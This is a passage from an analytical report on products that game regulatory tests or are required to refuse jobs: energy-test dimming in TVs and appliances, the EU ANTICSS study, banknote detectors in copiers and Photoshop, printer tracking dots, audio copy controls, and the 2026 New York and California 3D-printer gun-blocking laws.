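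No court decided which it was. In 2010 LG gave a court-enforceable undertaking to the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator. The ACCC's record describes only what LG "may have" done. LG agreed to disable energy-saving features during tests, and to test at least one model from each refrigerator family and ten television models a year. It also kept open its offer of compensation, which Avenell put at $331 per buyer. On Choice's figures, the refrigerators used an extra 138 kilowatt-hours a year, so at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, $331 would cover about 12 years of the extra electricity. The undertaking covered buyers' losses but included no fine.

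### The ten-minute video

Laboratories measure a television's power use while it plays a standard ten-minute video. In 2015 the testing project ComplianTV found that one Samsung set's power fell from 70 watts to about 39 within a minute of the video starting, according to What Hi-Fi?'s *Samsung rejects accusations of cheating on TV energy tests*. ComplianTV's report, which did not name Samsung, raised the possibility that some televisions detected the test but described this as "not proven".

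Samsung denied that its televisions recognized the video and said the drop came from "motion lighting", which dims the screen when much of the picture is changing. The feature phases in over 30 seconds so that viewers don't notice, and it had been on by default in all Samsung televisions since 2011. This explanation fits the timing of the drop.

The Swedish Energy Agency made a firmer accusation against another manufacturer, which it did not name. Its laboratory found televisions that "clearly recognise the standard film" and immediately dimmed the screen, according to What Hi-Fi?'s *Is TV energy testing flawed?* But Smith (2015), in a Fortune report on the Swedish complaint, wrote that nobody was suggesting Samsung or any other manufacturer had acted illegally.

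The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had noticed similar drops in power use in 2015, according to its *TVs May Be Consuming $1.2 Billion More Energy Than Expected*. It then tested two Samsung sets, one LG and one Vizio with both the official test video and more typical programs. Digital Trends reported that power use on one LG set fell by 58 percent during the official video but by only 13 percent during the more realistic one.

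The official test video has much shorter scenes than sports, dramas or news, according to NRDC's *Are Leading TV Manufacturers Exploiting Weaknesses in the Federal Energy-Use Test*. A feature that dims the screen in response to rapid cuts will therefore save more power in the test than almost anywhere else, even if its software does not identify the video. NRDC's comparison showed that the test understated these televisions' normal energy use, but it could not show whether engineers had designed the dimming around the video or had designed it for fast-moving programs and benefited from an unrealistic test. NRDC said the conduct "may not be illegal", though it "smacks of bad-faith".

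NRDC also complained about a behavior that didn't depend on recognizing a test. It checked 21 models from six manufacturers in stores and found that Samsung, LG and Vizio sets turned off energy-saving features, with little or no warning, when a user changed the main picture setting. This could raise energy use by 50 to 100 percent or more, but laboratories test televisions on their factory settings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is your flat-screen TV gulping more electricity than advertised?* reports that Samsung said most customers never change those settings and that NRDC estimated a third of households do. Both claims can be true. NRDC put the total cost to owners at $1.2 billion over ten years.

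LG said it had followed "both the letter and spirit" of the American test, according to MESA. Next TV's *Samsung, LG, Vizio Accused of Exploiting TV Energy Standards* reports that LG and Samsung publicly disputed NRDC's findings, although NRDC said none of the three companies had disputed the accuracy of its measurements when it shared them.

The power drops are well documented, but deliberate test recognition remains an allegation. The US Department of Energy responded by reviewing its test, and the European Commission promised to investigate any evidence of cheating and to outlaw defeat devices in consumer products. The latest edition of the international test, published by the standards body IEC (2023), now requires laboratories to turn off motion-based dimming before measuring a television's power. Australia's regulator had already imposed a similar remedy on LG's refrigerators. This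 approach works, but it gives manufacturers no credit for a feature that saves some energy at home.

### Changing the test slightly

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU funded a systematic search for similar tricks in appliances. The project, ANTICSS, ran from 2018 to 2021 and involved 19 organizations from eight countries. The Oeko-Institut, the German research institute that coordinated the work, published the results in the *ANTICSS Final Report* (2021).

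ANTICSS defined circumvention as designing a product, or writing instructions for testing it, so that it behaves differently specifically during the test and gets a better result. This definition covers the methods that the EU later banned in its 2024 ecodesign regulation, including automatic test detection and special instructions for laboratories.

ANTICSS used a weaker category, "jeopardy effects", for behavior that exploits a loophole in a rule or test without being circumvention. Such behavior typically also occurs in homes, but only rarely or in theory. LG's storage mode would probably fit this category, because it also worked when the owner was on vacation. When laboratory tests confirmed a jeopardy effect in a model, the project called that model "borderline to circumvention".

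The researchers approached 278 experts and collected 39 suspicious cases, of which 18 remained after a first review. They then tested 24 models, three in each of eight product categories.

The researchers ran the standard test, changed only the condition they suspected the product was designed to exploit, and ran it again. They might alter the room temperature or the weight of the laundry, or ignore instructions that the manufacturer gave only to laboratories. A small change should make only a small difference, so if the result moved by more than the tolerance regulators allow for measurement error, they looked for an explanation. EPA had done much the same in the 1990s when it altered the test cycle for truck engines.

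Six of the 24 models failed this check. ANTICSS classified one, a dishwasher, as a case of circumvention and the other five as borderline cases. The table shows four of the six.

| Product | What the standard test allowed | Standard result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | Laboratory removes a rack and rearranges other parts, on instructions that customers never get | 16 place settings | 12 place settings |
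| Washing machine | Loads of exactly 5 and 10 kg | 0.55 kWh at 5 kg | 0.95 kWh at 6 kg |
| Refrigerator | Door stays shut, so the clock display stays off | 169 kWh a year | 186 kWh a year |
| Oven | Laboratory takes out the shelf guides before measuring the volume | 71 liters | 62 liters |

The manufacturer lowered the dishwasher's measured energy use without special software, by telling laboratories to remove parts that customers would leave in. With those parts in place, the machine used 29 percent more energy per place setting.

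The oven's manual included a yogurt recipe that required an empty oven. Because of that recipe, the shelf guides counted as inessential and the laboratory had to remove them. Removing them added nine liters to the oven's measured volume, which improved its efficiency score, though the manufacturer may have sincerely intended the recipe for its customers.

The washing machine is the most suspicious of the four. A heavier load should generally take more energy, but this machine used 73 percent more at 6 kilograms than at 5, and its consumption then fell as the load rose to 10. It might have contained a sensor that recognized the exact test loads, which would be circumvention. Or it might have run efficiently whenever a customer's load was close to 5 or 10 kilograms, which would be borderline. Runs between 5 and 6 kilograms could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the project reported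 none.

The refrigerator resembled LG's. Its clock display came on whenever someone opened the door and turned off after the door had stayed closed for 24 hours. The owner could not turn it off sooner. The researchers measured the display's power separately and assumed the household would be away for 20 days a year. Including the display's energy use lowered the refrigerator's grade from A+++ to A++.

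Another oven in the borderline group cooled from about 190 degrees Celsius to 89 while the laboratory was measuring its energy use. It heated up again after the technician opened the door, in time for the temperature measurement.

ANTICSS did not prove that any of the 24 models detected a test automatically. It checked three washing machines and dryers for reactions to the laboratory's room conditions and found none. One television dimmed during the standard video, which cut its power use from about 95 watts to 85, but its manufacturer had declared 110 watts on the label. The manufacturer said it wanted a safety margin for differences between individual sets. Dimming is therefore poor evidence of cheating unless the manufacturer also claims the lower power use.

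These results do not show how common circumvention is, because the researchers chose models that looked suspicious. They also had not established that their altered tests gave repeatable results. The project estimated that circumvention could forfeit between 395 and 5,982 terajoules of primary energy savings a year. That estimate is even weaker, because televisions account for half of the lowest figure and two-thirds of the highest, and the project had cleared all three televisions it tested.

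### What the EU now bans

The EU's first ecodesign clause on test detection for displays took effect on December 25, 2019, more than a year before most of the regulation that contains it. It bans products designed to detect a test and automatically alter their performance to improve any figure the manufacturer declares. Britain kept the rule after Brexit. Under the British *Verification procedure for market surveillance purposes*, if a display model breaks the rule, that model and all equivalent models fail to comply.

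This clause would not have covered the ANTICSS dishwasher, because a technician altered it by hand. The European Union's 2024 regulation closed that gap with a wider ban, which also covers products still regulated under the older ecodesign rules. National governments set the penalties, which must include fines and temporary exclusion from public contracts.

The ecodesign clauses cover some conduct that the vehicle definitions of a defeat device do not. A defeat device has to weaken emissions controls, while the display clause applies to any declared figure, even when the product would comply without cheating. A television that cheated to raise its grade from A to A+ would break the rule even though both grades were legal. The clauses also have no exception for protecting the product from damage, an exception that European carmakers relied on heavily.

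The ecodesign clauses are also narrower than the American vehicle rule in one way, because they apply only to products that change their behavior for a test. LG's storage mode and Samsung's motion lighting operated both at home and in the laboratory, so a regulator would have trouble bringing either under the ecodesign ban, even in its 2024 form.

The companion rule on software updates has no equivalent in the vehicle definitions. The 2019 version for displays, in *Circumvention and software updates*, requires the user's consent before an update worsens performance. If the user refuses, the product must perform as before, so a manufacturer can't slow down or dim a television to punish its owner. *Circumvention*, the matching rule for dishwashers, also covers water use. Asking for consent makes some sense for appliances, since the owner pays the electricity bill, but it would make much less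 sense for vehicles, since other people breathe the exhaust.

Authorities still have to prove that a product detects tests, and the standard test alone can't prove it. Experts consulted by ANTICSS disagreed about whether an altered test could support a legal case. Some thought authorities could use it only to question the manufacturer, because it was not part of an official standard. Others argued that circumvention is an act of design, which authorities can prove with any lawful evidence. The project recommended writing altered tests into the standards to avoid the dispute.

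One of its laboratories, Re/genT, has built a spreadsheet that picks random conditions for testing refrigerators. A manufacturer that knew the range could still prepare for the test, but its refrigerator would have to perform well across the whole range.

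## Copiers, scanners and image software that refuse banknotes

Copiers and image editors refuse banknotes largely because central banks asked manufacturers to build in the refusal, not because the law requires it. Governments do punish counterfeiting and restrict pictures of money, but the system now used in scanners, printers and image software was developed by the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which says that manufacturers "voluntarily adopted" it.

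### A request that nearly became a law

The central banks of the Group of Ten set up a study group in the early 1990s because they were worried about color copiers and scanners, according to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*. In May 2000 they authorized work on a system aimed at home computers. An early report, Fraud Intelligence's *Making money*, describes them seeking cooperation from hardware and software companies and considering whether to cover every kind of copying device. They announced the resulting Counterfeit Deterrence System in March 2004, when it was already in some products. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) now has 36 members.

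For a while, European officials wanted to go further. In mid-2004, Pinsent Masons' *Don't bother trying to scan and print your banknotes* cited a newspaper report that the EU was drafting a law to force anti-forgery software into scanners and printers. That August, the European Central Bank's *Euro banknotes* (2004) confirmed that the bank wanted such a law, which would have required manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software to build in the group's detection modules. The bank had announced a public consultation.

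No EU-wide mandate appears to have followed. A year later, the ECB's *The euro banknotes* (2005) listed good security features, public education and police work as the three main defenses against counterfeits, and did not include compulsory detection software. The ECB's *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025) says the group "supports and uses" the technology, but the opinion does not call for a law requiring it.

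A mandate would have been hard to enforce on free software. On a technology mailing list, Declan (2004) doubted that the developers of GIMP, a free image editor, would care what a government demanded. Users could also remove the detector themselves, since anyone can edit the program's code.

A mandate in some individual country is harder to rule out. The central banks' public description of the system mentions none. Network World's *Cisco next time?* (2004) reported that Adobe had added the feature to Photoshop at the central banks' request, "not because of any law requiring it".

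### Rings, a watermark and a sealed component

Copiers use the older of two methods, which is to detect a pattern of five small circles repeated across the note at different angles. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist, discovered the pattern in early 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox color copier that refused to reproduce banknotes. He called it the EURion constellation because it resembled Orion and he had found it on a 10-euro note. On some American bills the circles are the zeros in small yellow numbers, and on one British £20 note they were the heads of musical notes.

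A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers* said that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet stopped a copier. Central banks have said almost nothing about the pattern, but a 1994 patent application suggests that the Japanese electronics company Omron designed it.

Image software recognizes banknotes by a digital watermark, a subtle pattern that designers work into the artwork. The American company Digimarc developed the watermark and, according to MacTech's *Photoshop CS uses anti-counterfeiting technology* (2004), wrote the detection code under contract to the central banks. The current contract runs to the end of 2029, according to Mitchell.

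Manufacturers receive the detector as a finished component. Steven Murdoch, then a computer security researcher at the University of Cambridge, reported in *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) that Adobe and Jasc, the maker of the image editor Paint Shop Pro, said they had no access to the detector's source code or to details of how it worked. He also listed HP printer drivers and Canon scanner software among the products that contained it.

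A user who tries to open an image of a protected note sees a dialog box saying that the application does not support unauthorized processing of banknote images and directing them to the central banks' website. The software cannot detect what the picture is for. Hyperallergic's *What Happens When You Try to Photoshop Money* reports that Photoshop also refused to open a picture of a Canadian $5 bill on which somebody had drawn Spock from *Star Trek*.

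Both methods have a great advantage over most attempts to recognize forbidden material, because central banks print the banknotes and can mark them. Nobody marks gun parts so that 3D printers can recognize them. The detector also depends on the mark, and in early 2004 Photoshop recognized the redesigned $20 bill but not the older one.

### What sets off the refusal

Murdoch tested the software by altering pictures of banknotes and recording which ones it refused. It accepted a picture of part of a £10 note that contained every known set of rings, but refused an almost identical picture, even after he blanked out the rings. This was evidence against the common assumption that the software looked for the rings.

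Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro produced the same results on borderline pictures, which suggested that they used the same code. Borderline pictures also took a few seconds longer to process than intact banknotes or unrelated images. Murdoch inferred that the detector ran a series of tests, starting with quick ones, and stopped as soon as the score was clearly high or clearly low.

A small piece of a note could trigger a refusal. On his scan of an English £20 note, the smallest square that did so covered about 1.5 percent of the image. But the software stopped recognizing the note when it was distorted enough.

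He never managed to make it refuse a picture that was not a banknote. Adobe said it had turned down earlier versions of the detector because they raised too many false alarms. A detector that mistakes a wedding invitation for money annoys a paying customer, so its designers preferred to let some banknotes through. Volkswagen's engineers had the opposite priority because false alarms did them little harm.

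### The Photoshop dispute

Adobe had not told customers about the detector in its $649 Photoshop CS. It confirmed the feature only after a customer complained in a support forum that the program behaved oddly with a picture of a $20 bill, according to CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*. "We sort of knew this would come out eventually," an Adobe spokesman told the Associated Press in a story republished by the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

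The same collection includes emails between Adobe and the central banks. In Foster's *Cat's out of the bag* (2004), a Federal Reserve official passes on a message that Kevin Connor, who was in charge of product management at Adobe, had sent to the Bank of Canada on January 7. Connor had drafted a reply to the angry customers and asked whether it was acceptable to the central banks, whose code Adobe had installed. The Federal Reserve official thought it needed only minor edits.

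Connor's draft admitted that Photoshop would block people from scanning banknotes even for lawful purposes. American law, for example, allows one-sided color pictures of money if they are much smaller or much larger than the real thing, so a designer acting legally could still be unable to open the file. Adobe told such customers to get approved images from their central bank, and to complain to the bank if it had none.

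That was easier in some countries than in others. In a later exchange that Foster (2004) forwarded, a central bank official wrote that the ECB had a restricted website for registered professionals and that Canada was still preparing its images. Japan essentially prohibited such pictures.

The official also reassured Connor about reports that users had found ways around the detector. He wrote that it was meant only to deter "casual or inadvertent copying", not to be "a perfect barrier", and that its weaknesses came from the effort to avoid disturbing ordinary users. Connor was not satisfied. He worried that the dispute would hurt sales and Adobe's brand, and he asked people outside Adobe how distorted, clipped or small a bill had to be before Photoshop would open it.

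In its public reply, reposted in DPReview's *Photoshop CS Adds Banknote Image Detection, Blocking?*, Adobe denied that this was a step toward becoming "Big Brother" and stressed that the technology belonged to the central banks. Connor had also argued in the draft that customers benefit, because nobody reimburses whoever is left holding a counterfeit bill. This is a reasonable argument for having a detector, but it does not explain why Adobe left its customers to find out by accident. Adobe kept the detector despite the complaints, and its *Photoshop and CDS* still tells customers that they cannot open detailed images of banknotes.

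### Dots on every page

Many color laser printers also print a pattern of tiny yellow dots across each page, which users are much less likely to notice than a refusal to copy. The dots encode the identity of the machine and often the date and time. Xerox and Canon developed the technique in the mid-1980s, but the public did not learn of it until October 2004, when news came out that Dutch authorities were using it to trace counterfeiters.

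The dots do not prevent counterfeiting, but they help police trace the printer afterward. Xerox said it added them to calm fears that people would use its color copiers to counterfeit money. That explanation does not settle whether a government asked for the dots or Xerox expected to be asked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has said that government documents it obtained suggest the major manufacturers secretly agreed to make their printers' output traceable. This is some evidence of official pressure, but it does not establish that there was a published legal requirement.

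Privacy advocates object that the dots appear on every page. They can identify the author of an anonymous leaflet or the source of a leaked document as readily as a counterfeiter. The CBCDG's *CDS* says that the central banks' own system does not track anyone and that independent tests have confirmed this, but the group does not name the testers.

Users can tell when a machine refuses to copy a banknote, but the yellow dots that printers add to pages are very hard to see on white paper. This and ordinary commercial secrecy let printer makers keep the dots quiet for almost twenty years.

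### What the counterfeiting figures can show

Central banks had good reason to act, since the share of counterfeit American bills produced digitally rose from 1 percent in 1995 to 40 percent in 2002, according to US Bureau of Engraving and Printing figures cited in Wired's *Currency Detector Easy to Defeat* (2004).

Euro counterfeits have become rarer since then, at least in proportion to the number of genuine notes. The ECB (2005) counted about 594,000 counterfeits in 2004, or roughly 66 for every million of the around 9 billion genuine notes. Bonini (2026) reports 444,000 in 2025, or 14 per million, a rate almost 80 percent lower.

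But the number of counterfeits fell by only a quarter. Most of the fall in the rate came from growth in the number of genuine notes, which was about 32 billion in the 2025 figures. In 2004 the ECB attributed much of that growth to hoarding and to demand from abroad. A hoarded note adds to the total without giving counterfeiters more opportunities, so the rate overstates the improvement.

The timing also provides little evidence that the system reduced counterfeiting. The ECB found that counterfeits leveled off at just under 50,000 a month from October 2003, when the software had only begun to appear and most computers still ran older programs. The effect on copiers can't be measured by comparing counterfeiting before and after the rings were introduced, because euro notes had carried them since their launch in 2002.

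Later changes have other plausible causes. The rate was 12 per million in 2021 and 16 in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes detected remains very low* (2024), and it reached 18 in 2024. The ECB links the earlier lows to the pandemic, according to Eunews' *False euros on the rise* (2025). The central bank also began issuing notes with better security features in 2013, and police have shut down several large print shops.

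The system mainly targets people who might try copying a $20 bill on an office machine and would give up when it refuses. The ECB says that most counterfeits found in 2025 had no security features or very poor imitations of them, so crude forgery persists, but there might have been much more of it without the detectors. The published figures cannot isolate the system's effect because they do not include the counterfeits it prevents, and they would be unlikely to show that one manufacturer's detector had stopped working.

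### Why no scandal followed

No manufacturer is known to have promised central banks a working detector and then secretly disabled it. The simplest explanation is that a company that did not want the detector could decline to install it. Microsoft said in 2004 that Windows did not include the technology, and no scandal followed. Volkswagen could not decline emissions controls if it wanted to sell diesels in America.

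Complying was also a small burden. The central banks supplied the software for free, and Adobe said it did not noticeably slow Photoshop. The main drawback was irritated customers, which worried Adobe in January 2004, but few people need detailed pictures of banknotes. Cleaning diesel exhaust properly, by contrast, had drawbacks that every buyer would have noticed.

Cheating would also have brought in little money. Counterfeiters are a small market, and a company known for supplying them would attract the police and embarrass its other customers. A scanner maker could hardly advertise that its product could copy banknotes, whereas Volkswagen could advertise its cars' performance without mentioning how it had achieved it.

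It probably mattered less that the detector came from an outside supplier. Manufacturers could not see how it worked, so they could not quietly make it more lenient, whereas Bosch had left Volkswagen free to adjust its engine software. But the manufacturer still writes the program around the detector and decides whether that program uses it at all.

These reasons make widespread cheating unlikely, but the lack of a scandal is weak evidence that every detector works. Mitchell mentions a series of agreements with manufacturers, but the terms are not public. The central banks' 2004 announcement, *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*, available from the BIS, refers to "several leading" manufacturers without naming them. Someone who successfully scans a banknote at home therefore cannot tell whether the scanner's manufacturer had ever agreed to block it.

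## Digital recorders and 3D printers required to refuse certain jobs

Central banks got their banknote detector into copiers and software mostly by asking companies to include it. But legislators have occasionally passed laws requiring machines to refuse certain jobs. The US Congress did this for digital audio recorders in 1992, and New York and California did it for 3D printers in 2026.

### One copy, but no copies of the copy

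Each time a cassette is copied, the new copy has more hiss. Digital tape recorders, which Japanese companies began selling in the late 1980s, copied without losing quality, so people could make perfect copies of a purchased disc and then perfect copies of those copies. Songwriters and music publishers sued Sony over the machines in 1990, and the music and electronics industries then reached a compromise and took it to Congress.

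The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required manufacturers and importers to pay a royalty on digital recorders and blank media, and required every recorder to contain the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. In return, the Act barred copyright suits over the sale of these recorders and over consumers' noncommercial copying of music with them.

The system relied on labels in the digital signal that showed whether anyone claimed copyright in the music and whether the source was an original or a copy. If nobody claimed copyright, the recorder copied freely. If the source was a copyrighted original, the recorder copied it and labeled the new tape as a copy. If the source was already a copy, the recorder refused. Someone who owned a disc could make ten tapes from it, but a friend who borrowed one of the tapes could not make another digital copy.

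The recorder only had to read a label, which made this refusal cheap to build and easy to test. But consumer recorders often labeled amateur musicians' own performances as copyrighted and then refused to copy them a second time. Users could also get around the system by connecting two machines through their analog sockets, with some loss of quality.

The Act banned devices and services whose main purpose or effect was to circumvent the system, with damages of up to $2,500 per device. No agency tested recorders before sale, so enforcement depended on lawsuits. But manufacturers had little reason to cheat, because the Act let them sell professional recorders without the system.

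### The Rio and the computer

In 1998 Diamond Multimedia introduced the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music. Users copied songs from a disc to a computer's hard drive and then to the player. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued to stop sales of the Rio because it lacked the copy management system and Diamond had paid no royalties.

The case, *RIAA v. Diamond*, depended on the Act's definitions. The Act covered devices that could copy a "digital musical recording", meaning an object that contained only sounds and material incidental to them. A music disc fits that description, but a hard drive also holds programs and other files. A federal appeals court ruled in June 1999 that the Act did not cover the Rio because the player copied only from hard drives. The Act did not cover computers either, because copying music was not the main purpose of their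 recording function.

The trial judge had worried that any company could escape the Act by passing music through a computer first. The appeals court accepted that this might be true but concluded that Congress had written the loophole deliberately.

Diamond had not circumvented a required behavior, because the law did not require the Rio to behave in any particular way. The player could not transfer its files to another device, so it was poorly suited to making copies of copies, which computers could do easily. The file-sharing service Napster appeared in the same month as the ruling, and the recorders that complied with the Act soon hardly mattered.

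### The broadcast flag

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried something similar for television in 2003. Broadcasters would add a marker, the broadcast flag, to digital programs. Receivers made on or after July 1, 2005, would have to recognize the flag and prevent people from redistributing the program widely over the internet. The protection only had to withstand an ordinary user with generally available tools.

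Libraries and consumer groups challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in May 2005, about eight weeks before the deadline. The court held that Congress had given the FCC power over how equipment receives a broadcast, but not over what the equipment does with the program afterward. Congress never passed a replacement, so manufacturers' compliance was never tested.

### Recognizing a gun part

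With no label to read, a 3D printer has to assess the object's shape before printing, but the file it receives may not describe that shape directly.

The user normally starts with a three-dimensional model. A program called a slicer cuts the model into thin layers and converts them into G-code, the instructions for moving the print head. The printer's firmware, or built-in software, then carries out those instructions. An Electronic Frontier Foundation article opposing the new laws includes an example of a simple rectangular part with a few holes, for which the G-code file has 173,490 lines.

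A detector can run in the printer's firmware or in the slicer. In the firmware, it would check every job but would have to reconstruct the object from the movements. A detector in the slicer would have access to the whole shape, but the printer would then have to reject instructions from any other slicer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 2047* (2026), describes both designs and a possible third that would use an authentication check to keep open-source programs usable.

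The detector would probably compare each shape with a library of known gun parts and reject close matches. In ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), a representative of Physna, which develops such software, called geometric search "mature" and ready for the job. But searching a catalog for similar parts is easier than stopping someone who is trying to disguise a part.

### New York's panel of experts

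New York put its requirement in a budget bill that became law on May 27, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The main provisions, in New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), bar a printer from starting any job until a detection algorithm has determined that the file would not produce a firearm or illegal firearm parts. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that carve objects out of a block.

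The state must first convene a working group of experts in fields including 3D printing, artificial intelligence, firearms regulation and consumer safety. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards, including ways to reduce circumvention. If it decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write any rules until the group changes its mind.

If the group recommends standards, the state has nine months to issue rules. The sales ban in New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) takes effect one year after that. If convening the group takes the full 90 days from the day the bill became law, and every later step also runs to its deadline, the ban would begin around May 2029.

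The state may also build a library of gun blueprints, including scans of seized weapons, and must share it with printer manufacturers, who need examples to build a detector. But if officials tested printers with the same files, a manufacturer could pass with software that recognized little beyond those files, much as carmakers tuned engines to a published test cycle. Officials could avoid this by withholding some designs for testing.

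The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales by anyone, and people harmed by a violation can sue. But the fine of $5,000 per product applies to a "gun industry member", which ordinarily means a business dealing in firearms, so it may not cover a company that sells only printers.

### What California took out

Early versions of California's AB 2047 were much stricter than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 26, 2026. They would have had the state's Department of Justice certify detection algorithms, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. By June 15 the bill relied on manufacturers' own attestations instead, and the enacted text, published in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes those attestations optional.

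| | Version of June 15, 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the sales ban | December 1, 2029 | One year after the department publishes its requirements, which depend on an outside standard |
| Accuracy | Standards must set acceptable rates for both kinds of error | Left to the department |
| Evasion by users | Blocker must substantially reduce foreseeable attempts | Left to the department |
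| Self-attestation | Compulsory for every model | Department may require it |
| Public list of models | Updated at least quarterly | None |
| Civil penalty | Up to $25,000 per violation | None stated |
| Disabling the blocker in order to make guns | Misdemeanor | No new crime |

The enacted law defines firearm blocking technology as hardware, firmware or other integrated measures "capable of ensuring" that a printer will not start a job until an algorithm has cleared the file. To clear a file, the algorithm must determine that it would not produce a firearm or a device for converting a weapon into a machine gun, so a file it cannot read should not print at all. But the definition by itself sets no accuracy requirement, and a detector that examined every file and cleared nearly all of them would meet it. The strength of the requirement will therefore depend on the performance standards that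 the department adopts.

The June version required those standards to cover accuracy and resistance to evasion but, sensibly, barred them from requiring perfection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation noted that an earlier version had required software that would "effectively prevent" a technically skilled user from evading the algorithm, and took the softer wording as an admission that the technology would not work. The new wording could equally be meant to describe accurately what a blocker can do, since a skilled owner can replace the firmware or build a printer from parts.

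The attorney general could inspect a model if its June attestation was incomplete or suggested that the blocker might not be effective. A manufacturer willing to lie could avoid inspection on these grounds by submitting a complete form that raised no doubts about the blocker. The bill allowed lawsuits over knowingly false attestations, but someone would first have had to discover that the attestation was false.

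According to CalMatters' digests, legislators in early July removed the provision that made it a crime to disable the blocker. On August 17 they replaced the fixed dates, the attestations and the sales ban with a duty to watch for an industry standard, and on August 28 they put a sales ban back. Both houses passed the bill three days later.

The enacted law makes it unlawful to sell a printer that lacks the required technology but sets no penalty. Prosecutors could probably enforce the ban through California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. Owners may keep the printers they have, but the enacted text lacks the June version's exemption for private resales of older machines, so the department would have to add that exemption by regulation.

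### Waiting for a standard

In 1992 Congress could name a copy management system that electronics and record companies had already agreed on. But California's 3D printer law depends on a standard that had not yet been written when Morales (2026) reported on the law in October, in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*.

The standard must come from ASTM International, a private organization that publishes technical standards for many industries. By July 1, 2027, the Department of Justice must start checking every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and if the standard shows that blocking is technologically feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own requirements. The sales ban begins a year later. If there is still no standard on July 1, 2029, the department may stop checking.

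Stevenson (2026) called the law "effectively neutered" in a trade publication article, *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*. He argued that ASTM will never issue the standard because reliable detection is impossible. Many gun parts have the same shapes as harmless parts, and if a detector allowed a toylike hand drill, designers would make guns that looked like drills.

That prediction is too confident. A standard can describe how to measure a detector's errors without guaranteeing that there will be none. ASTM also seems to have been preparing a standard. Legislative staff heard that it would appear a few months before September 2028, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026). On that schedule, the department could take until mid-2030 to publish its requirements, and the ban would start in mid-2031.

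A delay of about a year at ASTM would push the standard past July 2029, and the department could then drop the matter. ASTM writes its standards by consensus, in committees that manufacturers can join. Printer companies that dislike the mandate may therefore have some lawful influence over whether it takes effect.

As of early December 2026, neither state requires any printer on sale to have a blocker. Mir (2026), in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, warned that other states might copy New York's law before anyone has seen its rules work.

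### False alarms and missed guns

A detector can block a legitimate job (a false positive) or let a gun part through (a false negative). Gun parts are presumably a tiny share of what people print, so even a low rate of false positives can produce far more wrong refusals than correct ones.

Suppose the printers in a state receive a million jobs, of which 100 are gun parts. A detector misses 5 percent of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the other jobs. It stops 95 gun parts but also blocks about 5,000 legitimate jobs, so fewer than one in fifty of the jobs it blocks is a gun part.

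The manufacturer could make the detector more lenient. If it then wrongly blocked only 0.05 percent of innocent jobs but missed 20 percent of gun parts, it would raise about 500 false alarms and stop 80 gun parts. Roughly one refusal in seven would be correct, but four times as many gun parts would get through as before.

The 5 percent figure also holds only if people give up after one refusal. If someone kept submitting altered versions, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would get through would exceed one half by the 14th attempt. Real attempts would not be independent, because the user would learn from each refusal. A lenient detector would let a version through sooner.

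Manufacturers have more reason to prevent wrongful refusals than missed detections, because customers complain when their printer refuses to make a bracket but not when it prints a gun part. Adobe had the same reason to prefer a lenient banknote detector. Instead of secretly disabling its blocker, a printer company could set the threshold for a match so high that the blocker rarely acted. This might be legal if the law didn't require a particular error rate.

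To catch this, an inspector would need a set of gun-part files and a set of files for harmless objects that resemble gun parts, and the manufacturer should not have seen either set. The June version of the California bill called for limits on the rates of missed gun parts and false alarms, but it left the testing to the developer. Committee staff looked for existing performance standards for such detectors and found none.

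### Who would be stopped

Everytown for Gun Safety, the advocacy group that sponsored the California bill, argues that existing laws punish people after they have made a gun, while a blocker could stop them from making it. The group's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) describes recent police seizures, including 27 finished or nearly finished 3D-printed guns found in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. The bill's author, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cited an Everytown report that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024.

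That percentage doesn't show how many guns there were, and the broader figures are mixed. US police submitted nearly 27,500 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, but the federal report did not count printed guns separately. In California, recoveries of guns without serial numbers rose from three in 2013 to nearly 11,000 in 2021, then fell by 23 percent over the next two years. The state tightened its rules on gun parts in 2022, which may have contributed to the decline. Printed guns could still have increased over those two years while guns made from kits declined.

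Critics doubt that a blocker would stop criminals. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that his group supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026) that blockers, like software locks on music and films, try to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things.

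They are probably right about skilled and determined people. But some of the teenagers in Everytown's examples may have downloaded a popular design and printed it on an ordinary machine. A detector that recognized common files and slight variations on them could stop some of those jobs, much as banknote detectors deter casual copying. Whether that justifies checking every job on every new printer depends partly on how many people make guns this way, and no published figure counts them separately from more committed makers.

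The Electronic Frontier Foundation worries more that manufacturers could use the requirement to justify locking customers into their own software, and that governments could extend a database of forbidden shapes to copyrighted designs or political material. The foundation and its allies also say that printers are too weak to run the comparison themselves, so manufacturers would have to inspect customers' files on remote servers. That seems likely for a detector in a cheap printer's firmware, but a slicer runs on the owner's computer, which might be able to make the comparison locally and connect only to download new blueprints. The enacted California law neither requires nor forbids uploading files.

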